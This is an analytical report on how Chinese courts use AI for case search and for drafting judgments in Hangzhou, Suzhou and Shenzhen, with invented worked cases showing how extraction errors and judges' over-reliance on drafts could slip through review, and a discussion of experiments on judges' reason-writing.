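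The database was also too small to guide most judgments. It held 4,338 cases after about ten months, and it generally includes no more than two reference cases on the same legal issue. Finder asked some experienced judges in big cities about it, a sample she calls unscientific. All said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped with similar cases. But several found too few cases in any one area to make a proper comparison. One complained that the summaries left out too many facts, and that the original judgments were hard to find without party names or case numbers. A judge in that position can see how a case was decided but can't tell whether it resembles the current one.

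The November 2026 court conference called for automatic case suggestions. That call doesn't yet bind judges the way the database rules do, but if the suggestions become a rule, the duty to search will be much harder to separate from the use of AI than it was in 2022.

### Sun Yubao's warning, and the claim that judges take the easy way

Some of the criticism that accompanied the 2022 story came from inside the courts. Sun Yubao, a judge in a development zone of Yangzhou, in Jiangsu province, wrote in the Chinese magazine *Legality Vision* that people expected too much of AI as a cure-all and that the judge's role needed strengthening. "AI cannot do everything", he wrote, in The Decoder's translation. Jiangsu's courts already had deviation alerts, so he may well have had direct experience of such tools.

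Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, accepted in a peer-reviewed paper that AI might make justice somewhat more efficient and fair, but warned that it could reduce judges' discretion and make people dependent on technology. According to ADN America's summary, she also worried that control of the system lay with the few experts who wrote the code and supervised the database.

The Decoder also reported a more specific worry, that judges would follow the AI's advice even when it had picked unsuitable cases or laws, to avoid challenging the system. It attributed this to unnamed critics and offered no survey, case count or example. The worry is plausible, for much the same reasons that a judge might give in to a deviation alert. But in 2022 it seemed much more persuasive because judges supposedly had to explain every time they rejected the AI's advice. Without that duty, a judge in a routine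 case could close the window of suggested cases and write nothing.

The search rules might even discourage over-dependence, because a judge who is personally responsible for the accuracy of a search has a reason to read the results. That protection is weaker if an intern or a program has already chosen the five cases the judge sees. The judge can check that those five are similar, but cannot easily notice that a sixth case supporting the opposite ruling was left out.

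Search reports since 2020 should record the platform, the search method and how the judge used the results, which is the information needed to test the critics' claim. A researcher could use them to check whether judges who relied on automatic suggestions departed from the results more or less often than judges who searched by keyword. But outsiders cannot open the court files that contain the reports, and no court appears to have published these figures.

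## Hangzhou and Suzhou and the drafting of routine civil judgments

Courts in Hangzhou and Suzhou, two wealthy cities near Shanghai, tried out AI for drafting judgments in ordinary civil disputes, especially those over unpaid loans. The caseload in Zhejiang province, whose capital is Hangzhou, helps explain that choice. Provincial high court figures show that Zhejiang's courts received 159,900 new financial cases in 2023, about 87% of them over loans (Chen Zhenfei and Wang Huawei 2024, in the province's legal daily). In 2024 they received 200,400 and concluded only 173,200, also according to the high court (Chen Zhenfei and Gao Yuanxuan 2025).

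### Ten bank loans in one hearing

The best-known program is Hangzhou's Xiao Zhi, or "Little Wisdom". *How China's AI is automating the legal system* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, reports that Xiao Zhi 3.0 first helped a judge in 2019, in a single hearing of ten people who had not repaid bank loans, and that a decision was ready in 30 minutes.

In a local report published in the legal daily the day after the hearing, Chen Zhenfei (2021) instead dates it to 7 September 2021 and says it lasted just under an hour. The first version of the system went online in September 2019, and the court launched version 3.0 at the hearing. DW seems to have dated the hearing to the year of the first version.

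Judge Wang Zhi heard the cases at a tribunal of the Shangcheng District Court. The same bank had brought all ten, the facts were simple, and the same law applied to each. The cases proceeded together on an online platform, where Xiao Zhi guided the parties through the identity checks, the evidence and the defence. According to DW, the program also transcribes testimony, analyses case materials and checks information against databases.

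Neither account explains what Wang Zhi asked the borrowers or how he reached his decisions, and Chen Zhenfei does not mention software drafting the judgments. Gao Min (2022) reported in the same newspaper that Zhejiang's courts had a shared platform that produced legal documents with one click, but those documents could have been summonses rather than judgments. The hearing is therefore poor evidence about AI drafting, although people often mention it when discussing the subject.

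It is also weak evidence of how much time the software saves. The court compared the single hour with ten separate hearings over two days. But a judge can explain the procedure once to ten borrowers without any AI, so much of the saving probably came from hearing the cases together. An hour for ten cases also leaves less than six minutes for each borrower, which is enough to confirm an undisputed debt but little else.

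Version 3.0 can also run a hearing in which the parties never meet. A borrower can log in after work, and Xiao Zhi guides him through answering the claim and responding to the evidence. The judge presumably reads the record later. This is convenient for people with jobs, but if a borrower mentions a payment missing from the bank's list, the judge may not be there to ask about it.

### How fixed fields become a judgment

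In element-based drafting, a court first lists the facts that matter in one routine type of case. For a bank loan dispute, these include the principal, the interest rate, the date of default and any repayments. Each fact becomes a field in a template that already contains the sentences of the judgment.

The parties can supply some of the fields. A court in Dongguan has put online a standard answer form for bank-loan disputes, with boxes for the borrower to fill in and options to tick. Borrowers may enlarge the boxes but not change the fields, and anything else they think important goes on an extra page. Software can also extract fields from the documents in the case file.

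In an invented case, a bank lent Mr Fang 200,000 yuan at 6% a year. He paid the interest up to 1 January 2025 and then stopped. On 1 July 2025 he paid 56,000 yuan, and the bank sued for the rest. Under the contract, any payment covers interest first and then principal. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no penalty interest, and six months count as exactly half a year.

By 1 July Fang owed half a year's interest:

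200,000 × 6% × ½ = 6,000 yuan

His payment covered that and 50,000 yuan of the principal, so he still owed 150,000. By the hearing on 1 January 2026, another half-year's interest had built up:

150,000 × 6% × ½ = 4,500 yuan

The judgment should order him to pay 154,500 yuan, plus interest on the 150,000 until he pays it.

Suppose the scan of the bank statement is poor and the software misreads the payment as 5,600 yuan, which is less than the interest due on 1 July. The template then calculates everything else from the wrong number.

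| Field | Correct | With the misread payment |
|---|---|---|
| Original principal | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Yearly interest rate | 6% | 6% |
| Date of default | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| Repayment on 1 July 2025 | 56,000 | 5,600 |
| Principal still owed | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Interest owed on 1 January 2026 | 4,500 | 6,400 |
| Sum ordered | 154,500 | 206,400 |

Fang would have to pay 51,900 yuan too much. Of this, 50,400 yuan is the part of his payment that disappeared, and 1,500 yuan is interest on principal he had already repaid. The excess grows by 250 yuan for every month he takes to pay.

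Real loan judgments contain more that the software could get wrong. Gelonghui's *杭州銀行(600926.SH)*, a financial news item based on the Bank of Hangzhou's announcement, reports that in one Shanghai case the court ordered a company to repay the bank 837 million yuan in principal and about 341 million in interest, penalty interest and compound interest. The three kinds of interest made up 29% of the total, and two of them continued to accrue until the company paid.

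### Where the judge could catch the error

A judge can most easily catch Fang's missing money in the list of fields, before the software writes anything. Shanghai's courts asked for this kind of check in the tender notice for their digital court, which says judges should be able to see the rules the software uses to extract each field, correct the fields and save the changes. The judge would still need to compare the 5,600 with the bank statement, which takes seconds, because only checking that no field is empty will miss the mistake.

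Fang might also correct the figure himself, at the hearing or on the answer form, but this works only if he takes part and someone reads what he wrote.

Proofreading the finished draft helps much less, because the arithmetic is right and the facts agree with the result, since both come from the same wrong field. Comparing the draft with the bank's claim would work better. The bank knows it received 56,000 yuan and presumably asks for only 150,000 in principal, so an order for 200,000 should stand out. Software could make this comparison automatically. But if the bank also left the payment out of its claim, the draft and the claim will match, and only Fang or the bank statement can reveal the error.

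When a large language model drafts the judgment, the judge has to check the fields and then the draft. With a template, a judge who has confirmed the fields can largely trust the text if the template suits the case. A language model generates new text each time. It might state the repayment correctly in the facts but wrongly in the result, or add that Fang gave no explanation for his default when he gave a long one.

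### Suzhou's pilot and its 70%

Courts in Suzhou had automated some judgments before they tried a language model. DW reported in January 2023 that a court there used AI to examine evidence and write judgments in traffic-accident disputes, but did not name the court or say how much of each judgment the software wrote.

In November 2023 the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court had approval from the Jiangsu High People's Court to introduce a drafting system based on generative AI. *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*, an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily that relies on the Chinese outlet Pengpai News, reports that the court had already tested the system that year on disputes over financial loans, labour and housing leases. The system drafts from the electronic case file, information the court collects during the case, and a store of legal knowledge. This sounds like retrieval-augmented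 generation, but the newspaper gives too little detail to be sure. The court planned to extend the system to more complex cases.

Asia Business Daily put "70% accuracy" in its headline but reported in the text that the judgments were 70% complete. A judge has to write the remaining 30% of a draft that is 70% complete, whereas a draft that is 70% accurate would have three wrong statements in ten, and the judge might work faster without it. The text is more believable than the headline because it gives a separate accuracy figure of over 95% for the sections on the parties and the facts. Both figures come from the court, and the newspaper gives no method for either and mentions no outside check.

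Even "70% complete" could mean, for example, 70% of the words, of the required sections or of the judge's work. In Fang's case, the names, claim, defence and undisputed facts might well fill 70% of the judgment but leave the judge with nearly every decision that needs thought.

The 95% is just as hard to interpret. Suppose it means that the software gets 95% of individual facts right, and that a judgment contains 20 of them. If errors occur independently, the share of drafts with no factual error is

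0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and almost two drafts in three need a correction. Judges would soon learn to check everything. But suppose it means that 95% of drafts have no factual error at all. The software is then much better, and the judge is in a more awkward position, because on average 19 drafts out of 20 reward the judge's checking with nothing.

### What Suzhou reported later

By 2025 Suzhou's courts had a broader "judicial assistant" that reviews case files, answers judges' questions, drafts documents and supervises hearings online. About 655 judges had used it in 132,000 cases, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), which draws on a report by the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body.

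China Daily gives the period as "Jan 1, 2024, to Jan 31", which probably means the end of January 2025, because the figures work out at about 200 cases per judge and no judge could handle that many in a month. Over 13 months, 200 cases is close to a full caseload, which is roughly estimated at 210 a year nationally. These judges therefore seem to have used the assistant in most of their cases, though a judge who only asked it for a summary of the file may count as a user.

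The same China Daily account claims that in most cases the assistant cut the time for reviewing files and drafting documents by about half, but it does not give separate figures for the two tasks. Other courts claim similar savings, such as Hainan's 70% for written judgments. The breakdown is important for assessing over-dependence. The software is meant to reduce typing, but less time spent reading the file could mean either that the assistant finds the right page faster or that the judge no longer opens the bank statement.

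In November 2025, Zhao Yating, a judge at the Kunshan People's Court, described generating more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click after a hearing, according to CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*. Kunshan is a smaller city administered by Suzhou. Her figure is nearly the same as the one Suzhou's court gave in 2023, although language models had improved greatly since then, so it may be a customary estimate rather than a measurement.

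Zhao's case fell outside the three types of case in the pilot. It concerned whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe, which a judge cannot decide just by filling in a date and a sum. Before the draft was written, the assistant had sorted the file, summarised the elements of the case and highlighted the main legal questions. If it had missed a question, Zhao would have had to notice the omission herself.

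Zhao told CGTN that human judges still needed to work on the language and style but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". This reverses the expected division of work, in which the machine writes tidy prose and the judge supplies the reasons and the result. The Supreme People's Court set out in 2022 to lighten judges' clerical work, but deciding whether a company took enough care is not clerical. Zhao may have decided the case at the hearing and been pleased that the draft matched her decision. However, CGTN was presenting a success story, and it gives no example of a draft she rejected.

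### Least harmful or least noticed

Over-dependence on AI arguably does the least harm in routine disputes, because the law is settled, most of the facts are in documents, and a typical error is a wrong sum that a court can recalculate on appeal. In *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, Shuai Yinan (2020) found that assistance systems have trouble recognising and reasoning about complex, novel and high-profile cases, and argued for limits on their use, which would imply keeping AI to simple loan disputes.

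Judges and assistants also make mistakes without AI, and one who writes the same loan judgment for the fortieth time that month can drop a zero. Software sometimes catches such mistakes. A system in Shenzhen flagged inconsistent loan agreements and interest rates, according to a judge whom Newsgd quotes. Ferrari and colleagues also cite the argument that every hour judges spend on simple tasks is an hour they can't spend on work that needs their skill. If Fang's judge saves 30 minutes and spends them on a contested labour case, the public may gain even if a few more loan judgments contain errors.

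Few people are likely to notice errors in routine cases. A borrower who knows he owes the bank money may not work out the interest himself, and 51,900 yuan may be too little to justify hiring a lawyer for an appeal. The top court's figures on corrected rulings would not include his case if he never complained. Courts in Zhejiang concluded 173,200 financial cases in one year, so a wrong sum in one of every hundred would affect more than 1,700.

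Evidence from the United States suggests that checking can be cursory even when people do it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines California cases in which a company that buys unpaid debts asks the court to rule in its favor because the borrower did not respond. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements, and the study concludes that even diligent courts are prone to error under such pressure. It proposes AI software that checks the requirements and quotes the passage in the file that supports each finding, while attorneys and judges make the final decision. This design at least directs them back to the evidence, whereas a finished draft gives a hurried judge a reason not to read the evidence.

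Software can also repeat one mistake across many cases. Tired assistants will make different mistakes, but a program that misreads the layout of one bank's statements may make the same error for every borrower of that bank. In a joined hearing like Hangzhou's, all ten judgments could contain that error, and they would look more reliable because they were consistent with one another.

Some cases look routine but are not. Chen Zhenfei and Wang Huawei describe one in which Cai borrowed 100,000 yuan from a small-loan company for one month at 1.2% a month. The company paid out the money and immediately signed a notice assigning the debt to a consulting firm. Zhejiang's high court chose the case as a model of a lending business disguised as the transfer of debts. Because the amount, term and interest rate all look ordinary, a template for bank loans would produce a clean draft, and the judge would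 have to read the assignment notice to see that something was wrong.

So an error in a loan case usually does less damage than one in a complex case, but it is more likely to go uncorrected and to recur. Whether the total harm is larger depends on error rates that no court has published. Those rates would at least be easy to measure in routine loan cases, because there is generally one correct figure for the sum owed. An outside accountant with access to the files could recalculate the sums in 500 loan judgments from the bank statements, compare them with the software's first drafts, and count how many of the drafts' wrong sums the judges had corrected.

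## Shenzhen's language model for writing a judge's reasons

Shenzhen's courts have handed more of the writing to AI than courts in Hangzhou or Suzhou have. Since June 2024, their judges have been able to use a large language model to write the reasoning section of a judgment. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to generate judicial opinions. The qualification is fair because Suzhou's courts were already testing generative drafting in 2023, though only on a few types of case.

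Much of what outsiders know about how judges use the system comes from one of these two researchers, Liu Zhuang, an associate professor of law at the University of Hong Kong. He has followed the project since its early days and described his findings in an interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026).

### How the court built it

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began the project in 2023. Its judges had too many cases, ChatGPT had appeared the year before, and the Supreme People's Court had just called for courts to combine AI closely with their work. The court worked with a Chinese AI company that Yicai does not name. According to Liu, the court acted more like a technical partner than a customer. It paid for the work and also assigned eleven judges to it full time. Liu compares them to product managers at a technology company, because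 they both used and developed the software and had to make sure it suited judges' daily work.

Putting judges on the project partly answers the concern, raised by Zheng Xi in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025), that companies that build court AI end up taking part in adjudication. A programmer who decides how software should list the issues in a dismissal case is making a legal choice, and in Shenzhen a judge could make it instead. But Shenzhen had 1,173 judges in late 2024, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, so fewer than one in a hundred worked full time on the first version. By September 2026, 40 judges had helped develop the system and more than 300 had tested it, according to a court white paper summarised in Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026).

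The white paper gives seven months from the start of formal development to launch, while Yicai gives a year. Both may be right if the partners spent the first few months planning. In January 2024 the court tried out a module that checks new filings, and on 28 June it opened the system for all civil and commercial cases. Modules for administrative and criminal cases followed.

The developers started from an existing model, which Yicai describes only as a leading Chinese-language model of the time. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on specialised texts, including all current statutes, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations; judgments from the public website and the People's Court Case Database; legal books and articles; and material from an internal platform where court staff ask and answer legal questions.

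At launch, the training data came to about two trillion Chinese characters. The legal texts can hardly account for all of that. The public website held about 137 million decisions in late 2022, and even if the developers used every one, each would need to average

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 137,000,000 ≈ 14,600 characters

to reach two trillion. Routine judgments are much shorter. The figure therefore probably includes the general text that the original model learned from, and it doesn't show how much law the model read.

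Yicai also reports that the model was about the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5, so the comparison is only a rough guide. It is also out of date, because the Shenzhen system's developers have since updated the underlying model and added others.

The court runs the system on a network physically separated from the internet. This protects the parties' files, but it also prevents outside researchers from giving the model a test case to see what it writes.

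### From the case file to the hearing

The developers divided a judge's work into five stages and 85 procedures, and looked in each for steps where software could help. An invented case shows what a judge sees. Ms Tang worked for five years as a sales manager at an electronics company, earning 10,000 yuan a month. The company dismissed her for emailing a price list to another firm, which its staff handbook forbids. Tang sues for unlawful dismissal and claims 100,000 yuan, which is two months' pay for each year of work. She says her manager told her to send the list. In one line near the end of her statement, she adds that nobody at the company showed her the handbook.

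The system first reads the electronic file, extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence, and builds an index. The white paper claims that in some situations this reduces a day's reading to tens of minutes, by the court's own estimate, after which the judge checks and corrects the result.

The system then summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues. In Tang's case, these might be whether she sent the price list to an outsider and whether her manager had authorised it.

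Before the hearing, the system suggests questions for the judge to ask. It might suggest asking Tang who received the email and asking the manager about a chat message from that morning. It also shows the judge legal rules that the court has built into it, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet based largely on court and government material. The court told Liu that the suggested questions most helped less experienced judges, who could use them to learn quickly how to run a hearing.

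During the hearing, the software records what each side says and analyses it in real time. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told the state news agency Xinhua that it had prompted her to ask more pointed questions. Newsgd reports that the software flagged inconsistent loan terms in a long-running dispute, and that her questions about them settled it in a single hearing. In that case the software gave the judge more to check, which is the opposite of over-dependence. But Fu was describing a success to state media, and one case is little evidence of how often the software's questions are useful.

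After the hearing, the system drafts the judgment, including the reasoning section. Liu regards this as its core function.

In 2026 the court added agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. When a judge asks a question about a case, the agent decides what to look up and answers from the file. Agents for particular types of dispute can also extract the key facts, do legal calculations and analyse the case in more depth. In Tang's case, an agent could work out the 100,000 yuan from her contract and payslips. Other agents remind the judge of the next procedural step and, once the judge confirms, draft procedural documents or prepare the file for the archive. Agents that answer questions about the evidence might affect who wins, though archiving a closed file is unlikely to.

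Another module monitors each stage of a case and warns of possible problems. The fact sheet links this monitoring to making judgments more uniform. As in Shanghai, the same system both helps and supervises judges.

### Decide, draft, revise

In the process Liu and Li describe, the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final text of the judgment.

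Suppose Tang admits at the hearing that she sent the price list. Her manager denies telling her to, and the judge finds his account more convincing. The judge provisionally decides that the dismissal was lawful and that Tang should get nothing.

The judge enters this decision and asks for a draft. The model has the file, the hearing record and the decision, and it can use retrieval-augmented generation to look up law in an official database. It writes that the handbook forbids sending prices to outsiders, that Tang admits doing so, that the chat messages do not show an instruction, and that the company could therefore dismiss her.

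The judge then revises the draft, correcting a date and adding a sentence about why she believed the manager. Her first decision was only provisional, so she may also change her mind. If she does, she can ask for a new draft or write the reasons herself.

The judge decides whether Tang should win, and the model writes reasons for that decision. If the judge had decided in Tang's favor, the model would have written reasons for that result too, probably just as fluently. A persuasive draft is therefore weak evidence that the decision is right, although it may seem stronger to the reader. Liu and Li worry that such drafts reinforce a judge's first view, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence of this.

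How much the model decides depends on what the judge enters. According to the white paper, the judge must already have settled the facts, the law and the result, and the system may not produce a conclusion with one click. If Tang's judge enters all her findings, the model mostly turns them into prose. But if she enters only that the claim fails, the model has to supply the grounds. It might rely on the handbook or on a general duty of loyalty to an employer, and Tang would need different arguments on appeal depending on which it used. Liu and Li's three steps are consistent with both practices, and public accounts of the system do not show which is more common.

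Judges also give instructions like this to human assistants. A good assistant who can't justify the result may tell the judge that the file doesn't support it. According to the fact sheet, Shenzhen's system can do part of this by comparing documents and prompting the judge to rule on points that look doubtful. It might well detect two different dates for Tang's email. It is unclear whether it would ever warn the judge that the decision itself looks wrong.

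Newsgd reports that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. The report does not separate judgments from shorter documents such as notices. If the figure includes reasoning sections, judges probably used to spend some of the time saved testing their decisions by trying to justify them. They can still do that while revising, but only by deliberately looking for problems in a text that already reads well.

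### Facts and issues that arrive before the decision

Liu stresses that the AI makes no substantive judgment. In his view, it can't yet judge facts, and its main role is to help with legal reasoning after the judge has decided. This fairly describes the drafting step, but the same system summarises the facts and lists the disputed issues before the judge decides anything.

In Tang's case the summary left out the handbook. Chinese law generally requires an employer to make its rules known to staff before it can rely on them, so the one line about the handbook in her statement might have won Tang the case. The judge made her own decision, but on only two of the three issues. The later steps are unlikely to reveal the omission. The suggested questions follow from the same two issues and the draft answers both, so the draft matches the summary when the judge compares them.

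The omission could still be caught. Tang or her lawyer can raise the handbook at the hearing. The court may also have built in a requirement that employers prove their staff knew the workplace rules, in which case the software could prompt the judge to ask. A judge with a heavy caseload might have skimmed the statement and missed the same line without the system. Built-in requirements could even make such oversights rarer than before, at least on issues that the people who wrote them anticipated.

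*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) argues that screen design influences how judges use a model's text. The argument is based on two American opinions by Judge Newsom, who consulted language models, and the paper does not study Shenzhen. But it applies easily to a list of issues. A screen that shows two neat issues makes the list look complete. If the screen also showed which parts of Tang's statement the summary did not use, the judge would have a reason to look at them. The court could also have the judge write down the issues before seeing the software's list, much as Wu and Lin suggest for sentencing in Shanghai, though this would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

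Yicai reports that some people inside the courts also fear that AI that drafts judgments and suggests outcomes could go beyond "assisting" and in substance affect judges' independence. Liu replies that Shenzhen has not built a machine that takes in a case and puts out a result, and that writing reasons with AI is different from letting AI decide. He is right about the design, but cases like Tang's, in which the judge decides after seeing only part of the dispute, are harder.

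### What judges told Liu

Between July and November 2024, Liu interviewed about twenty judges and developers in Shenzhen, and he has kept in close contact with them since. At first, quite a few judges resisted the system because learning a new way of working takes effort. Most changed their minds after they tried it and found that it made them faster, and they began to use it often.

One experienced judge, who mainly hears complicated company cases, told Liu that he might overlook some details even if he wrote down every fact in a case, but that "AI does not forget". Having the whole file available is an advantage in a dispute with thousands of pages, but a model can still leave an important line out of its summary of a document it was given, as in Tang's case. A judge who believes the software never forgets may stop rereading the documents, and would then be unlikely to notice what it had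 missed.

Judges who handle small-loan cases remained largely uninterested in the system. Their cases rarely need complicated reasoning, so a tool that writes reasons saves them little work. Others thought the system was too weak for the most complicated cases, and one judge found it least useful for both the simplest and the most complicated ones. But some judges with long experience of company disputes said they had used it to generate reasons in many complicated cases. The disagreement may come partly from what the judges asked it to do, since a judge who already knows why one shareholder should win needs much less from the model than one who hopes it will work out the accounts.

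Hangzhou and Suzhou began with routine loan cases, where a judge can often check the result against a bank statement. In Shenzhen, the judges with the most use for the drafting tool seem to have harder cases, which may have no single right answer to check against. This makes errors in the reasons harder to see, although these judges may also read their drafts more carefully because the cases are difficult.

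The court's own usage figures differ sharply from the interviews. By late 2024 judges had used the system in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Newsgd, which would be surprisingly high if small-loan judges hardly used it. As with Suzhou's assistant, a case probably counts even if the software did only a small part of the work, such as checking the initial filing, so the 95% doesn't show that judges used it to write their reasons.

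A vice-president of a court told Liu that AI might make the strong stronger, because judges who use it well would decide cases faster and the others would fall behind. The court's view that suggested questions help inexperienced judges implies a smaller gap. Both could happen, since a new judge may learn to run hearings from the software while an older colleague who dislikes it falls behind. Training could help, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes AI training in China's justice system as neither mandatory nor systematic. If court leaders compare judges by how many cases they finish, slower judges will also feel pressure to read drafts more quickly before accepting them.

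Twenty interviews can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Some were with developers, so Liu interviewed fewer than 20 of the city's more than one thousand judges. The interviews took place in the first five months after the launch. By September 2026 the system had gone through three major redesigns and more than 500 smaller updates, so some complaints from 2024 may no longer apply. The interviews also relied on judges' own accounts of their work, and judges who check less than they used to may not notice the change.

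Liu also has ties to the government as deputy director of a Ministry of Justice laboratory. He considers court AI a low-risk step with large benefits, and Southern Metropolis Daily quoted him supporting the project when the court released its white paper. In April 2026 the court published guidelines on AI together with several research institutes, according to AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI*. Liu has nevertheless raised the possibility that AI reinforces judges' errors and called for courts to publish more of their judgments.

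### Whether judges will keep deciding first

Liu and Li argue that the pattern of deciding, drafting and revising will stay the same however far AI advances, because judges, not machines, are accountable for judgments. In 2026 Liu told Yicai that the pattern would not change for at least ten years. If he is right, the risk of over-dependence is limited, since the judge always reaches a view before the model drafts reasons for it.

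He gives two reasons. AI cannot yet judge facts or understand complicated evidence, and even if it could, judges would still be responsible. The first reason applies only while AI has these weaknesses, so a claim that holds however far AI advances must rest on judges' responsibility.

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 policy limits AI to an auxiliary role, however advanced the technology becomes, and the court repeated this in its work report in March 2026.

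But these rules, which establish who is responsible for the judgment, do not specify the order in which a judge works. Tang's judge would be just as responsible if she asked for two drafts, one for each side, and signed the better one, or if she let an agent suggest the result and agreed with it. The policy might forbid the second practice if she did not really think about the case, but it would be hard to tell from outside whether she had.

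Responsibility is also a weaker incentive than it sounds, because judges are not liable for ordinary carelessness, and signing a plausible draft that overlooks the handbook would probably count as only that. Meanwhile, judges are under constant pressure to save time. According to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Shenzhen's judges finished an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day.

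The software itself supports the pattern better. It requires judges to enter findings before they get a draft, so they must at least have some findings by then. The system also records its own analysis, the points at which the judge makes a decision, and what the judge does on screen. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen court, told Xinhua that this makes the process traceable and establishes clear accountability. A supervisor could use these records to see whether a judge entered a decision before or after reading the model's analysis. However, the court can change the design at any time, and the 2026 agents already give judges more analysis before they decide. The Supreme People's Court wants high-level AI assistance throughout the process by 2030, which suggests that this shift will continue.

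Judges could also keep following this pattern of deciding, letting the model draft and then revising, but revise less over time. A judge who rewrites half of each draft in the first month might only correct a date and sign two years later. The pattern could therefore be stable in Liu and Li's sense even if judges depend far too much on the model.

Liu proposes publishing all judgments to counter public distrust. In a survey that Yicai cites, fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system. Courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023, and about 11 million in 2025. Publishing more would help lawyers find poor reasoning. But a published judgment contains only the final text, so readers can't tell what the judge thought before the model wrote its draft, or how much of the draft she changed.

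Liu says that many judges in China and abroad already use commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT privately, and he argues that a system inside the court is safer because the court can control it. This private use casts doubt on the claim that responsibility keeps judges deciding first, since these judges are fully responsible for their judgments and nothing in a commercial chatbot makes them decide before they ask. A judge could describe Tang's case to DeepSeek at home, ask who should win, and enter the answer in the court's system the next morning as her own provisional decision.

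## An experiment on whether ready-made reasons entrench a judge's first decision

In Shenzhen, the judge decides before the model writes, which leaves the decision to her but may make a wrong one harder to undo. Liu and Li suggest that a model asked to justify a provisional decision returns well-organized reasons for it, so the judge becomes more confident and loses the chance to catch a mistake by writing the reasons herself. Liu called this the "echo of bias" in his 2026 interview with Yicai.

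In Tang's dismissal case, the judge has provisionally decided that Tang loses. If she writes the reasons herself, she has to explain why the handbook's rule applied to Tang, and she may then look for proof that Tang ever saw the handbook and find none. The model can write a smooth paragraph that goes straight from the rule to the breach, skipping that question. The judge recognises her own view in it and finds it better argued than it was in her head.

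The echo differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's mistake, because the judge makes the mistake and the AI writes reasons that support it. A more accurate model should make automation bias less harmful, because people would have fewer errors to accept. But Liu told Yicai that the echo could grow stronger as models get better at writing reasons, since a good argument for a wrong decision is more convincing than a clumsy one.

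The two can also combine. If the draft falsely states that Tang signed for the handbook, a judge whose decision fits that claim may miss the error. Liu and Li, quoted in Nielsen and colleagues' essay on screen design, warn that judges "can easily overlook errors that align with their decisions", so that hallucinations get through a review meant to catch them.

Liu sounded calmer in 2026, when he told Yicai that the Shenzhen system was very unlikely to state false facts, because it looks up the law in an official database and Chinese judges cannot cite earlier cases in their reasons. His claim about earlier cases is too strong, since judges must respond in the judgment to some cases that the parties cite. Even if such errors are rare, a judge may still miss those that support the decision she has already made.

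### Why writing might change a judge's mind

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight. Wanting a particular answer can have a similar effect. The Open University's *Empirical evidence* describes an experiment by the psychologists Balcetis and Dunning, who showed people a shape that could be the number 13 or the letter B. One reading earned them orange juice and the other an unpleasant health drink, and they tended to see the one that earned the juice. A busy judge also has a reason to prefer one answer, because changing her mind about Tang would require a new draft and put her behind on her other cases.

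Writing an opinion can make a judge reconsider her first decision. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a result that seemed right and find that they can't. Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, give two reasons to expect written reasons to restrain judges. Writing may make them think harder, and it makes them more accountable because others can examine the decision. A judge who revises an AI draft still publishes reasons under her name, so she remains accountable, but she does much less of the writing.

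Liu tested the effect of writing on Chinese judges years before courts had language models. His doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), reports experiments with 145 judges from Zhejiang who were attending training classes in Hangzhou. They read a short case about a Ms Long, whom three men had robbed in her car. To get her wallet back, she drove after their motorcycle and hit it, injuring one of the men, who later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter.

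Half the judges also learned that Long was an official and that the stolen money came from a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, so it should not have affected this case. Judges who decided straight away were significantly harsher if they knew about the bribe, but knowing about it made much less difference among judges who first had to write their reasons.

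Liu made another group of judges wait one minute before deciding, instead of writing first, and this reduced the bias in a similar way. This suggests that writing helps largely because it makes judges stop and think. The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions. According to Liu, they had begun to doubt their first reaction, and a judge who receives a confidently worded draft may never do so.

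He then used a second case as a check, in which the extra fact was that the defendant had offended before. The law allows judges to punish repeat offenders more severely, so the difference in sentences was legitimate, and writing did not reduce it. The judges who wrote seem to have become better at ignoring irrelevant facts, rather than more lenient or cautious in general.

The judges' accounts of their own bias were unreliable. When Liu asked how often feelings about the parties affected their decisions, about 73% answered never or only in extreme circumstances.

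The closest test of whether ready-made reasons entrench a judge's first decision is in a later version of this work, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018). The paper added an experiment on judges who delegated the writing of reasons, much as American judges delegate it to law clerks. Delegation reinforced their biases. If a human helper's reasons have this effect, a model's could plausibly have it too.

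### How far this applies to Shenzhen

The same finding also makes AI look less unusual, because many Chinese judges already leave drafting to assistants. A judge who replaces an assistant with a model may therefore lose little self-correction. She does lose a colleague who might object to the result, although a junior assistant may hesitate to tell a judge that she is wrong.

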